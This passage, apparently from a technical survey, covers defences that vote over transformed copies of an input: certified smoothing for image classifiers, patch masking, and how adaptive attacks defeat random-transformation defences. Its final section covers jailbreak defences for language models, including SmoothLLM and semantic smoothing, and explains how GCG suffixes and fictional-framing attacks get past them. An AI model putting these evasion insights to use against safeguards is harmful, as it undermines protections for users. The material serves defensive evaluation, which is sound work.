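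Part of the improvement over the earlier 31% comes from the classifier, which scores 88.6% on its own. The classifier also mattered on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With the same diffusion model, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7% for an older type of network and 63.0% for a newer one trained on more data. A customer who wraps a strong commercial model could therefore expect a better result than one who wraps a weak model, if a good denoiser exists for their kind of image. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs may be a poor denoiser for X-rays.

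A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps and adding a little fresh noise at each. Carlini and colleagues ran it for a single step instead, and the output was blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The usual many steps gave sharp pictures but added false details that misled the classifier. Under heavy noise, even the single step can add false content. At radius 3.0, certified accuracy was 13.1%, lower than that of the best methods that train the classifier on noise.

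In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trace part of the remaining loss to the denoiser's errors, which leave images slightly different from those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier using the denoised images it classified worst. At radius 0.5 this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62% to 74%, measured on only 100 images. Only the supplier could do this training, because it requires the classifier's weights.

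### Models that answer in text

Smoothing counts votes for labels, but many current APIs return sentences. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add noise to the image, leave the user's text unchanged, and use a second language model either to label each response as harmful or harmless or to group responses that have the same meaning. The wrapper then treats each label or group as a class and counts the responses in it as votes.

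The judge makes mistakes, and the proof allows for them. If it puts a share ε of responses in the wrong one of two classes, and *q* is the lower bound from its counts, the corrected bound is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, the corrected bound is 0.944. It is higher than q because errors that are equally likely in both directions pull every count towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the wrapper can safely use q without knowing ε if q is above one half and the judge is right more often than not.

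This conclusion depends on the judge being equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless responses, which is doubtful for a judge of harmful content. Suppose 55% of the responses to noisy copies are harmful, and the judge labels every harmless response correctly but labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 61.5% of all responses harmless, and with enough copies the wrapper certifies "harmless" for an image that mostly produces harmful responses. The judge's overall error rate is only 16.5%, so a developer would need to measure the two kinds of error separately.

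Seferis and colleagues also argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with little loss. This matters for large models, where each answer is slow and expensive. Using fewer copies does reduce the largest provable radius. At noise of 0.25, cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers it from 0.95 to 0.62.

A safety filter doesn't have to use a majority vote. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, flag an input as unsafe if the share of noisy copies that the model calls unsafe exceeds a threshold τ, which can be far below one half. For changes to an image alone, the radius becomes

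R = s(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

If p_A is 0.90 and *s* is 0.25, a threshold of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.32 and a threshold of 0.1 gives 0.64. With the lower threshold, an attacker has to make a larger change to get an unsafe image past the filter, but the filter will also flag more harmless images.

Delattre and colleagues' main result covers an attacker who changes both an image and its caption. The two can each be harmless alone but harmful together, as in many hateful memes. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates for the image and the text do not together certify the pair, because changes can stay within both limits and still alter the joint answer. They derive a single certificate for the pair instead. Certificates for text-only prompts raise other problems, which belong with attacks on language models.

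In all these cases, the certificate applies to a label attached to the response, and the wording can still vary. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification suits image-processing components better than whole systems, and that current guarantees mostly don't cover attacks on how a model follows instructions.

### Masks against stickers

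An attacker in the street can't adjust every pixel of a camera's picture but can put a sticker on a road sign. The attacker can change the pixels within the sticker as much as they like, so a limit on the total length of the change helps little. Defences against such patches instead assume a limit on the patch's area, and they hide parts of the image rather than adding noise.

*CrossCert* (2024) divides the defences that recover the right label into those based on voting and those based on masking. In a voting defence, each copy might show only a narrow strip of the picture. Suppose the wrapper sends 100 such copies and a patch can touch at most 20 of them. Changing 20 votes can close a lead of at most 40, so any label that leads by more than 40 votes is safe. But many models can't recognise anything from a single strip.

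Masking defences hide a small area and leave the rest visible. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) covers every possible position of the patch in turn and compares the predictions. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, point out that its guarantee is only to detect an attack, so an attacker can make the system refuse to answer. Their own method always returns a label, and it works with any image classifier:

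1. The wrapper makes a set of copies, each with one square masked out. It chooses the squares so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.
2. If the model gives every copy the same label, the wrapper returns that label.
3. Otherwise it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and applies every mask to it again, as a second mask. If all these doubly masked copies keep the same label as before, the wrapper returns it.
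4. If no minority label passes this test, the wrapper returns the majority label.

The proof requires the model to be right on every doubly masked copy of the clean image. On an attacked image, the mask that covers the patch produces a copy identical to a masked clean image. The model labels this copy correctly, so a wrong label can't win unanimously in step 2. The copy also keeps the right label under every second mask, so the right label passes the test in step 3. A copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch. One of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right label, so the wrong label fails the test. If the wrong label has the majority, the right label is in the minority, passes the test and replaces it.

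Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks with a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 84.8% to 83.9%, a much smaller loss than smoothing causes. De-randomized smoothing, an earlier defence, had 44.4% accuracy on clean images and 14.0% certified accuracy.

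The method is also cheaper than smoothing. A clean image usually needs only the first 36 queries, which would cost about 12 cents at Clarifai's price. Checking every pair of masks takes 666 different images and would cost about two dollars. The method uses no random noise, so it has no error probability.

The developer has to assume a maximum patch size, and the guarantee fails if the real patch is larger. For the 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues' formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, each hiding about 8% of the image. Certified accuracy falls to 20.5% for a patch half as wide and half as high as the image. Two patches of 1% each are also harder to defend against than one of 2%. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for the two patches and 63.2% for the single patch.

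Later work extends the method, but some extensions help customers more than others. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts it to classifiers that return several labels for one image, as commercial tagging services do. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains the classifier on masked images. The proof still applies to the trained model, but the training requires access to the weights.

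### What the guarantee depends on

Each proof covers one kind of change, up to a set size. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels or dimming it can change the pixel values by far more than any radius in the table of votes, even though the picture looks almost the same. A certificate against faint, noise-like changes across the whole image does not cover a large sticker, and vice versa.

A certified answer can also be wrong. If the task model labels every noisy copy of a dog as "cat", 10,000 votes certify "cat" with a radius of 0.80. A program that answered "cat" for every picture would get the largest possible radius each time. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the researchers know the right labels, but on live traffic the developer sees only the answer and the radius. PatchCleanser has the same limit, since its certificates apply only to labelled images.

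An attacker may have changed a live image before it arrives. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.375, the original would have got the same answer as long as the change was smaller than 0.375. If the change was larger, the attacked image may get a wrong answer and still have a large certified radius.

The proof covers the whole wrapped system, as Salman and colleagues stress. The original model is as fragile as before, so another customer who queries the API directly gets no protection. The wrapper's answer also has no certificate when it is just the model's answer on the untouched image. This happens if the wrapper returns that answer whenever it looks confident, as in the cost-saving rule from O'Brien and colleagues, or falls back on it when the vote abstains. If the wrapper shrinks a photograph before adding noise, the radius applies to changes in the shrunken version.

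The error probability applies to each run. At α = 0.001, up to 100 of 100,000 certificates may be false. An attacker who submits an image a thousand times, with fresh noise each time, might get one wrong answer even within the certified radius.

The count assumes that every query goes to the same model. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues allows a model that answers at random, but the lower bound on p_A assumes that the votes are independent draws with one fixed probability. A supplier may replace the model halfway through 10,000 queries, or divide the traffic between two versions, without telling customers. If the old version always answers "dog" and the new one always answers "cat", a count that is 70% "dog" describes neither of them. PatchCleanser has a similar weakness, because its proof compares labels from two rounds of queries and assumes that the same picture gets the same label in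 both. The developer has to repeat the certification after an update, but a customer may not know that one has happened.

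## Attackers who take the wrapper into account

A certificate holds against every attacker who stays within its limit, but most wrappers don't have one. The only way to test how well these wrappers resist attack is to attack them, and the result depends on how well the attack suits the defence. An attack aimed at the task model alone may fail just because a crop or a blur disrupts it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to target the whole defended system. Several defences that combine transformed copies looked strong until someone tried an adaptive attack on them.

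### Random transformations as a defence

Cropping or resizing an image can often spoil adversarial changes, because the attacker tunes them to one exact arrangement of pixels. If the wrapper also chooses the crop at random, the attacker can't know in advance what input the task model will receive.

Chuan Guo and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each introduced a defence of this kind in 2017. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested both in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and the paper's appendix describes how they work. Guo and colleagues' defence cuts 30 random patches of 90×90 pixels from a 299×299 image and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Xie and colleagues' defence resizes the image to a random size between 200 and 330 pixels, pads it with zeros to 331, and queries the model once.

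The resizing defence came second in a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference. But Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that its designers did not test it against attackers who knew the transformations.

In 2019, Raff and colleagues took the idea much further with BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which has 25 kinds of transformation, including noise, blurring, colour changes and JPEG compression. For each copy, it applies several randomly chosen transformations in random order and at random strengths. Raff and colleagues reported that its accuracy under attack was 24 times that of earlier defences. An API customer could run the same transformations in a wrapper, but could not train the task model to cope with them.

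### Attacking the average answer

The standard way to attack an image classifier is to change the image in many small steps. At each step the attacker uses the gradient to find which pixel changes would increase the model's error, and keeps the total change within a limit. A defence that crops the image at random interferes with this because the gradient for one crop may be misleading for the next.

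Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with the randomness by attacking the average. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

E_θ[ L(f(t_θ(x + δ)), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and *f* the task model. θ is the random choice of transformation, t_θ the transformation, and L the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. E_θ is the average over all the choices the defence might make. The attacker estimates this average at each step from *m* random transformations, so an attack of *k* steps needs k × m gradient calculations.

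A developer who has a copy of the task model can use the same method to test a wrapper. Athalye and colleagues used it against the cropping and resizing defences, with 1,000 steps and 30 samples per step, and reduced accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to zero against both.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the averaging was necessary. They repeated published attacks on five defences with a single sample per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. With averaging, these attacks had all succeeded 100% of the time.

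| Defence | What it does | Gradient calculations with averaging | Without averaging | Success without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | votes over random crops | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | resizes and pads at random | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | switches off parts of the network at random | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | keeps only the strongest signals in the network | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
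| Roth and colleagues | uses noise to detect attacked images | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Only the cropping and resizing defences are random transformations that a wrapper could use to make copies. The defence from Xiao and colleagues isn't random. The attacks on cropping and resizing succeeded with far fewer calculations than researchers had thought necessary. Gao and colleagues explain that an attack with many small steps goes through a new random transformation at each step, so it averages over the transformations anyway.

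Averaging helps the attacker when the randomness is stronger. With heavy Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) and 1,000 gradient calculations, a targeted attack, which tries to produce one particular wrong label, succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten samples per step and 34.8% with one.

### Why BaRT seemed to work

BaRT resisted attacks for longer because some of its transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. To attack their own defence, Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks' gradients instead.

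Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, because the original code and weights were not public, and found that the networks used to imitate its transformations were poor approximations. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but a crop can move a pixel much further. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rebuilt defence classified 88% of unattacked images correctly, and its accuracy was 52% under the original style of attack. Accuracy fell to 36% when the attacker ignored the transformations in calculating the gradient, and to 25% when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they existed.

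The researchers then tried to build the best defence of this type by using an automated search to tune the strengths and probabilities of 33 transformations. They kept only versions with usable gradients so that they could test the result properly. Their strongest attack reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 6.3%, while ordinary expectation over transformation reduced it only to 70.8%, which would have made the defence look successful. The stronger attack used the same information but produced steadier gradient estimates, partly by averaging the model's scores over the copies before calculating the loss.

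So an evaluation can include expectation over transformation and still greatly overstate how well a defence works. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, did even worse in this test, leaving accuracy at 85.5%. It usually stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, but a randomised defence may classify the same image correctly on the next try.

The tuned defence did better on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.9% accuracy. Two adversarially trained networks kept 45.3% and 46.9%, with about the same accuracy on unattacked images.

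### Robustness that comes from errors

Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust random transformations. If the task model is invariant to the transformation, meaning it gives the same answer with or without it, attacking the wrapper is the same as attacking the model. If the model is not invariant, the transformation can disrupt an attack, but it also causes mistakes on ordinary inputs.

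They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and the inputs of each class follow a bell curve with variance 1 centred on the class label. The best classifier labels any input above zero as +1 and the rest as −1. An input of class +1 is above zero with probability Φ(1), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so accuracy is 84.1% for this class and, by symmetry, for the other.

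Suppose an attacker can move any input by 0.5. An input of class +1 is still classified correctly only if it started above 0.5, which has probability Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. Of the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, 69.1/84.1 = 82.2% are still classified correctly after it. Gao and colleagues call this share robust accuracy.

The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to every input. This moves the two centres to 0 and 2 and doubles the variance, but the classifier still divides the classes at zero. It now correctly classifies 50% of class −1 and Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of class +1, or 71.1% on average. Under attack, these figures fall to Φ(−0.5/√2) = 36.2% and Φ(1.5/√2) = 85.6%, or 60.9% on average. The surviving share is 60.9/71.1 = 85.7%, so by this measure the defence appears to help.

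Next the defender retrains the classifier on the altered inputs, which moves its threshold from 0 to 1. Accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% without an attack and Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% with one. Finally the defender takes a vote over many random additions. The random numbers cancel out, and the voted answer is "+1" exactly when the original input is above zero, which is the same rule the classifier used without the defence.

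| Stage | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The values in the "right under attack" column are never higher with the defence than without it. The defence looks useful in the last column only because adding the random number makes the classifier get many inputs wrong even without an attack. The inputs it still gets right are, on average, harder to attack, so the surviving share rises.

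If a customer's wrapper adds the same random numbers and takes a vote without retraining, the effective threshold is −1. Accuracy is then 73.9% without an attack and 62.1% with one, both lower than with no wrapper. If the random numbers averaged zero instead of one, the vote alone would restore the original classifier.

Gao and colleagues prove, under narrow assumptions, that the surviving share always falls as invariance rises. They assume that the added number has mean 1 and variance 1, that the attacker can move an input by 1, that retraining only shifts the threshold towards its best position, and that a vote over very many copies comes last. With an attacker this strong, the classifier is right on exactly 50% of all attacked inputs at every stage. The surviving share falls from 70.4% to 65.8% to 59.4% only because accuracy on unattacked inputs rises. This popular measure can therefore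 mislead, and the theorem doesn't prove that random transformations are useless for real images.

Their experiments on images support the same conclusion, though. With Gaussian noise of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a targeted attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time against a network that had not trained on noise, but that network classified only 14.7% of unattacked images correctly. Training on noise raised accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. For a smaller version of BaRT with up to six transformations, training raised accuracy above 90% and the success rate to nearly 100%.

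A denoiser can replace retraining, so Gao and colleagues also doubt the robustness reported for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. They could not test this doubt because attacking eight small images took several hours on their hardware. None of this affects the certified radii from randomized smoothing.

### The best case for flips and crops

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence for plain averaging. Its wrapper averages the model's scores over the original image and mirrored and slightly shifted copies. It chooses the shifts once and keeps them fixed, so there is no randomness to disrupt an attack, and gradients pass through the wrapper intact. The researchers ran AutoAttack on the whole wrapper and counted an image as safe only if all four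 of its attacks failed.

On CIFAR-10, the wrapper raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 16.18% to 29.81%. Accuracy on unattacked images also rose slightly, from 92.58% to 93.42%. But the attack in this test could change each pixel value by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. Researchers usually allow 8, and at that limit the accuracy of an ordinary network drops to about zero. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the wrapper raised accuracy under attack only from 0.72% to 1.68%, even at the smaller limit.

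The wrapper also helped networks already trained to resist attacks. It raised accuracy under attack by an average of 2.04 points across seven of them, at the usual limit of 8 levels. The strongest network rose from 63.29% to 64.55%. Pérez and colleagues report results for the best set of copies for each network, which probably overstates the gains a little. One extra query can provide most of the benefit. For one network, adding only the mirrored image gained 1.70 points, compared with 2.38 for the best set, which added seven copies.

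These gains are consistent with the number-line example. An image network is never perfectly invariant, so the attacker has to find one change that works on the original, the mirror image and the shifted copies together. That is slightly harder, so the gain is small.

The gain also depends on how the network was trained. All seven networks were trained on flipped and shifted images. Pérez and colleagues tested one of them with blurred copies, which it had not been trained on, and its accuracy under attack fell by 2.9 to 7.4 points. They also trained a network without shifted images, and adding shifted copies lowered its accuracy under attack from 48.6% to between 41.4% and 47.0%. Accuracy on unattacked images also fell in all these cases, so a customer who sees such a fall on a labelled sample should not expect the same copies to protect against attacks.

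### Two recent defences under adaptive attack

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) defends CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. CLIP converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. ATAC makes five copies of an image, one mirrored and four rotated, and measures how each copy's embedding differs from the original's. For ordinary images these differences point in scattered directions, but for attacked images they point in mostly the same direction. When the directions are similar enough, ATAC moves the original embedding a long way in the direction that should undo the attack.

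Across 13 datasets, CLIP alone classified 0.1% of attacked images correctly, and ATAC raised this to 80.9%. The attack was not adaptive, since it targeted CLIP and ignored ATAC. The result is also suspicious, because ATAC's accuracy was lower on unattacked images, at 60.2%. Su and Balogh explain that the attack pushes an image directly away from its correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. When the attack instead pushed images toward a particular wrong class, ATAC's accuracy on six datasets fell from 81% to 35%.

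Another warning sign is that accuracy rose to 89% when the attack could change each pixel by half the full brightness range. An attacker with that much freedom could turn every picture plain grey, so the attack was clearly not using it well. When Pérez and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their wrapper, accuracy fell as it should, reaching 0.01% as they raised the limit to 64 levels.

Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of ATAC. The first tries to avoid triggering the correction and reduced average accuracy on six datasets from 76.7% to 24.3%. The second deliberately triggers the correction in the wrong direction and reduced accuracy to 7.2%. An earlier defence did worse, with accuracy falling to 1.3% under a similar attack. But a real attacker could use whichever attack works on each image, or find a better one. Customers could use ATAC only if the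 API returned an embedding for every copy, rather than just labels or probabilities.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) tests a defence called SAFER mainly against transferred attacks, in which the attacker prepares images on a substitute model. SAFER, an add-on for test-time adaptation, makes four random copies of each image, all blurred or filtered. It discards the version that agrees least with the others and uses a weighted average of the rest both to answer and to update the model. It needs access to the model's internal features and weights, so it can't run through an API.

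On a set of paintings, the adaptation method TENT classified 5.0% of attacked images correctly without SAFER and 73.1% with it. Replacing the attack with AutoAttack, still prepared on the substitute, made almost no difference. The supplement also reports an attack on SAFER itself, using expectation over transformation. One random sample per step cut accuracy to between 13% and 18%, and eight samples cut it to 6% or 7%.

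Replacing SAFER's weighting with a plain average gave almost the same results under this attack. Koziak and Guo conclude that the weakness lies in the random copies, not in how SAFER weights them. This matters for API customers because their wrappers usually combine random copies in simpler ways.

### Attackers who can only send queries

All these adaptive attacks used the model's gradients. If the API serves a model whose weights anyone can download, an attacker can compute the gradients too, and the results apply directly. Otherwise, the attacker has to learn from the API's answers, by making small changes to an image and keeping those that lower the score of the correct class. If the API returns only labels, the attacker learns less from each query, so the search takes longer.

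Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses only the model's output scores, so Pérez and colleagues' results show how much their wrapper hinders an attacker limited to scores. On CIFAR-10, the wrapper raised the accuracy of the seven robustly trained networks under Square by 0.2 to 1.0 points. On ImageNet, the one network they tested gained 2.6 points. The lack of gradients made more difference than the wrapper. Without a wrapper, one CIFAR-10 network kept 59.4% accuracy under Square and 53.1% under the strongest gradient attack.

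Their copies were fixed, so this test doesn't measure the effect of randomness. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations make attacks harder for someone with few queries. They explain in their own summary of the work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, that the randomness adds noise to the attacker's search. They don't measure the added difficulty, but a rough calculation shows how it could arise.

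Suppose a small change to an image lowers the correct class's score by 0.01, and the wrapper's random choices make the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single query for each version of the image can't reveal the difference. To measure it with a standard error of 0.005, the attacker needs about 200 queries for each version, or 400 in total. If the wrapper had no randomness, the attacker would need only two.

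This protection weakens as the wrapper averages more copies to make its answers steadier. If it averages five copies with independent variation instead of using one, the variance of the score falls to a fifth, and the attacker needs only a fifth as many repeats.

The developer also pays for the attacker's queries. At Clarifai's 2026 price of 0.32 cents per request, each query to a wrapper that makes five copies per image costs the developer 1.6 cents, so an attack of 10,000 queries would cost 160 dollars. Limiting how many queries each user can send therefore protects the developer's budget as well as the model.

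Randomness can help an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If an altered image fools the wrapper 10% of the time, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Sitawarin and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested AutoAttack. Accuracy was 85.5% when they judged each finished image on fresh random transformations, but 77.3% when they counted a single mistake at any point in the attack as a success for the attacker. A wrapper can make resubmitting the same image useless by always applying the same transformations to it, but the attacker can get new transformations by changing a single pixel.

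### Attacks prepared without the wrapper

An attacker can avoid the wrapper's randomness by preparing images on the bare API. These images also fool the wrapper to the extent that the task model is invariant to the wrapper's transformations. If the model gives similar outputs for an image and its mirrored or slightly shifted copies, an image that fools the model will probably also fool it on most of the copies.

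Su and Balogh tested ATAC alongside averaging over flipped and cropped copies, the method from Pérez and colleagues, on images made to fool CLIP. With changes of at most 1 brightness level, average accuracy over the 13 datasets was 35.4% with the copies and 3.2% without. With changes of up to 4 levels, it was 8.6% with the copies and 0.1% without. On unattacked images, accuracy with the copies was 63.0%. The wrapper stopped many of the faintest attacks, but an attacker could defeat it by changing the pixels slightly more, without knowing that it existed. These attacks used CLIP's gradients, so someone with only API access would need many queries to match them.

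The attacker can avoid most of those queries by training a substitute model on similar data. Attacks prepared on a substitute can work because models trained for the same task often make related mistakes. The match is imperfect, so the transformed copies have more chance to undo the damage. In Koziak and Guo's test on paintings, the original model, without adaptation or copies, was right on 12.4% of images prepared on a substitute. A plain average over transformed copies, also without adaptation, was right on about 47% towards the end of the test. Of their results, this is the closest to an API wrapper.

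The protection may not last against an attacker who also knows about the augmented copies. Such an attacker could add the wrapper's transformations to the substitute model and use expectation over transformation there, with as many calculations as they like. Neither Su and Balogh nor Koziak and Guo tested this combination. It would probably do more damage than an ordinary transferred attack, but less than an adaptive attack that uses the real model's gradients.

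Keeping the transformations secret gives limited protection. Gao and colleagues note that attackers can infer from a wrapper's answers what it does to its inputs, then average over the same transformations on their own computers. Changing the transformations from time to time outdates such a copy, but it does not help much against images that fool the bare model so thoroughly that they still fool it after most crops and flips.

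## Harmful requests and planted instructions sent to language models

Attackers usually want an image classifier to give the wrong label, whereas with a chatbot they more often want it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. AI companies train their models to decline some requests, such as a request for malware, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. A developer who passes users' text to a model can try to stop jailbreaks by sending several altered copies of each prompt and taking a vote on the responses.

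Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of characters and fail after almost any change to it. Voting over a model's answers to altered copies of the prompt has worked well against these jailbreaks, but much less well against semantic attacks, which work through the meaning of fluent text. The copies have to keep the meaning of honest requests, so they tend to keep the meaning of an attack too.

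### Random characters and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, designed a wrapper for attacks that add a machine-optimised suffix, a string of apparent nonsense, to a harmful request. It has four steps:

1. The wrapper makes N copies of the prompt and changes a share *q* of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one continuous stretch.
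2. It sends every copy to the task model.
3. A judge, such as a list of refusal phrases or another language model, labels each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half the responses are jailbreaks, the wrapper returns one of them at random. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

Without a defence, suffixes from an attack program called GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models. Using more than six copies of the prompt, each with some characters replaced, reduced the success rate to below 1% on both. Two copies reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The attack takes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, far more than the defence uses for each prompt.

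This defence gives honest users worse answers. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in 20 copies of each prompt lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9% and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues reduced this loss by returning the model's answer to the original prompt whenever the vote came out safe. They report similar protection, which is hard to reconcile with the rule as they describe it. If the random changes break an attack, the vote comes out safe, and the wrapper then returns the model's answer to the original attack prompt. A developer who wants to use that answer should first check that the model answered most of the copies rather than refusing them.

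The fourth step is also odd, because a wrapper that has just judged a response harmful could withhold it, using only one query to the task model. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested a filter in which a language model screens its own responses. On Vicuna, the filter let through 30% of the fluent jailbreaks written by a program called PAIR, compared with 46% for SmoothLLM with replaced characters. The filter also did less damage to honest requests. The gap was much smaller when the attacker targeted each defended system directly, with attacks succeeding 44% of the time against the filter and 48% against SmoothLLM.

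### How many changes break an attack

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM under a strong assumption. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do. Let α be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. The probability that the vote defeats it is then

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

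Here *t* is the number of copies that defeat the attack, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten copies and ties counted as safe, the defence holds 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8, 62.3% if it is 0.5, and 3.3% if it is 0.2. In the last case, a single altered copy would hold 20% of the time, so voting makes the defence worse when α is low.

The value of α depends sharply on *k*. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of such a prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.78 and a vote over ten copies stops it 99% of the time. If it takes twelve, α is about 0.09 and the vote almost never stops it.

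SmoothLLM's guarantee, unlike the image certificates from randomized smoothing, depends on *k*, a property of the attack that a developer can't determine from an incoming prompt.

The sharp threshold is also unrealistic. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in attacks on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that success declined gradually. For machine-optimised suffixes on Llama 2 with replaced characters, they fitted the curve

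success after *k* changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

It levels off at 1.3%, not zero. For one continuous overwritten stretch, the curve they fitted levels off at 4.3%.

Their certificate therefore allows some altered copies to remain dangerous. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least *k* changes in the suffix still succeeds with probability at most ε. For replaced characters, this gives

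α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least *k* changes fall in the suffix)

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a company accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the wrapper changes 24 characters. The probability that at least six of these changes fall in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.93. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough for a 95% guarantee, but by the voting formula two are enough.

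That is probably too optimistic, because the curve pools many attacks and the formula requires a separate α for each. If every attack survives in 5% of copies, voting removes nearly all the risk. But the pooled figure is also 5% if one attack in twenty survives in every copy and the rest survive in none, and voting then removes none of the risk. A developer who measures ε should therefore check how the surviving copies are distributed across the attacks.

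The certificate also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM because the wrapper has no usable gradient. It did no better than the ordinary attack. This is only weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because earlier image defences also withstood attacks built on poor approximations.

### Rewording instead of random characters

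Ji and colleagues replaced random character changes with edits meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. Their semantic smoothing has a language model correct the prompt's spelling, put its verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, or translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat it. The wrapper then takes a vote on whether the responses comply with the request. In one version, a small network trained on examples of attacks and harmless requests chooses the operation for each prompt.

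The table gives results for Vicuna against PAIR, in per cent. The attacker developed the prompts for the second column against the undefended model and those for the third against the defended system. The last column is the share of responses to harmless requests that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Defence | Success, attack on bare model | Success, adaptive attack | Honest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
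| None | 100 | 76 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 46 | 48 | 58.7 |
| Paraphrases | 40 | 64 | 76.0 |
| Summaries | 28 | 38 | 63.1 |
| Operation chosen by network | 20 | 34 | 84.4 |

Paraphrasing stopped more than half the attacks prepared on the undefended model, but it reduced the adaptive attack's success rate only from 76% to 64%. Each test used 50 harmful requests, so the difference is six requests.

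Faithful paraphrasing can do little against a semantic attack, which might use a fictional setting or a claimed profession to make a harmful request seem acceptable. A good paraphrase keeps the setting, the claim and the request because they are all part of the text's meaning. The model then receives the same argument in different words, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on all the copies together. Rewording may still help if the model's refusal depends on a particular phrase, but it can just as easily replace a phrase that would have triggered a refusal.

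Summaries did better because they preserve less of the original prompt. Ji and colleagues explain that a summary can drop the fictional context that misled the model. Summarising also drops details that honest users need. Someone who asks for a polite complaint about a kettle, under 100 words and with no mention of the receipt, may get a long letter that mentions the receipt. A novelist may fare worse, because removing the story from a question about a villain's plan can make a harmless request look harmful. In the table, summaries lowered results for honest users by almost 24 points.

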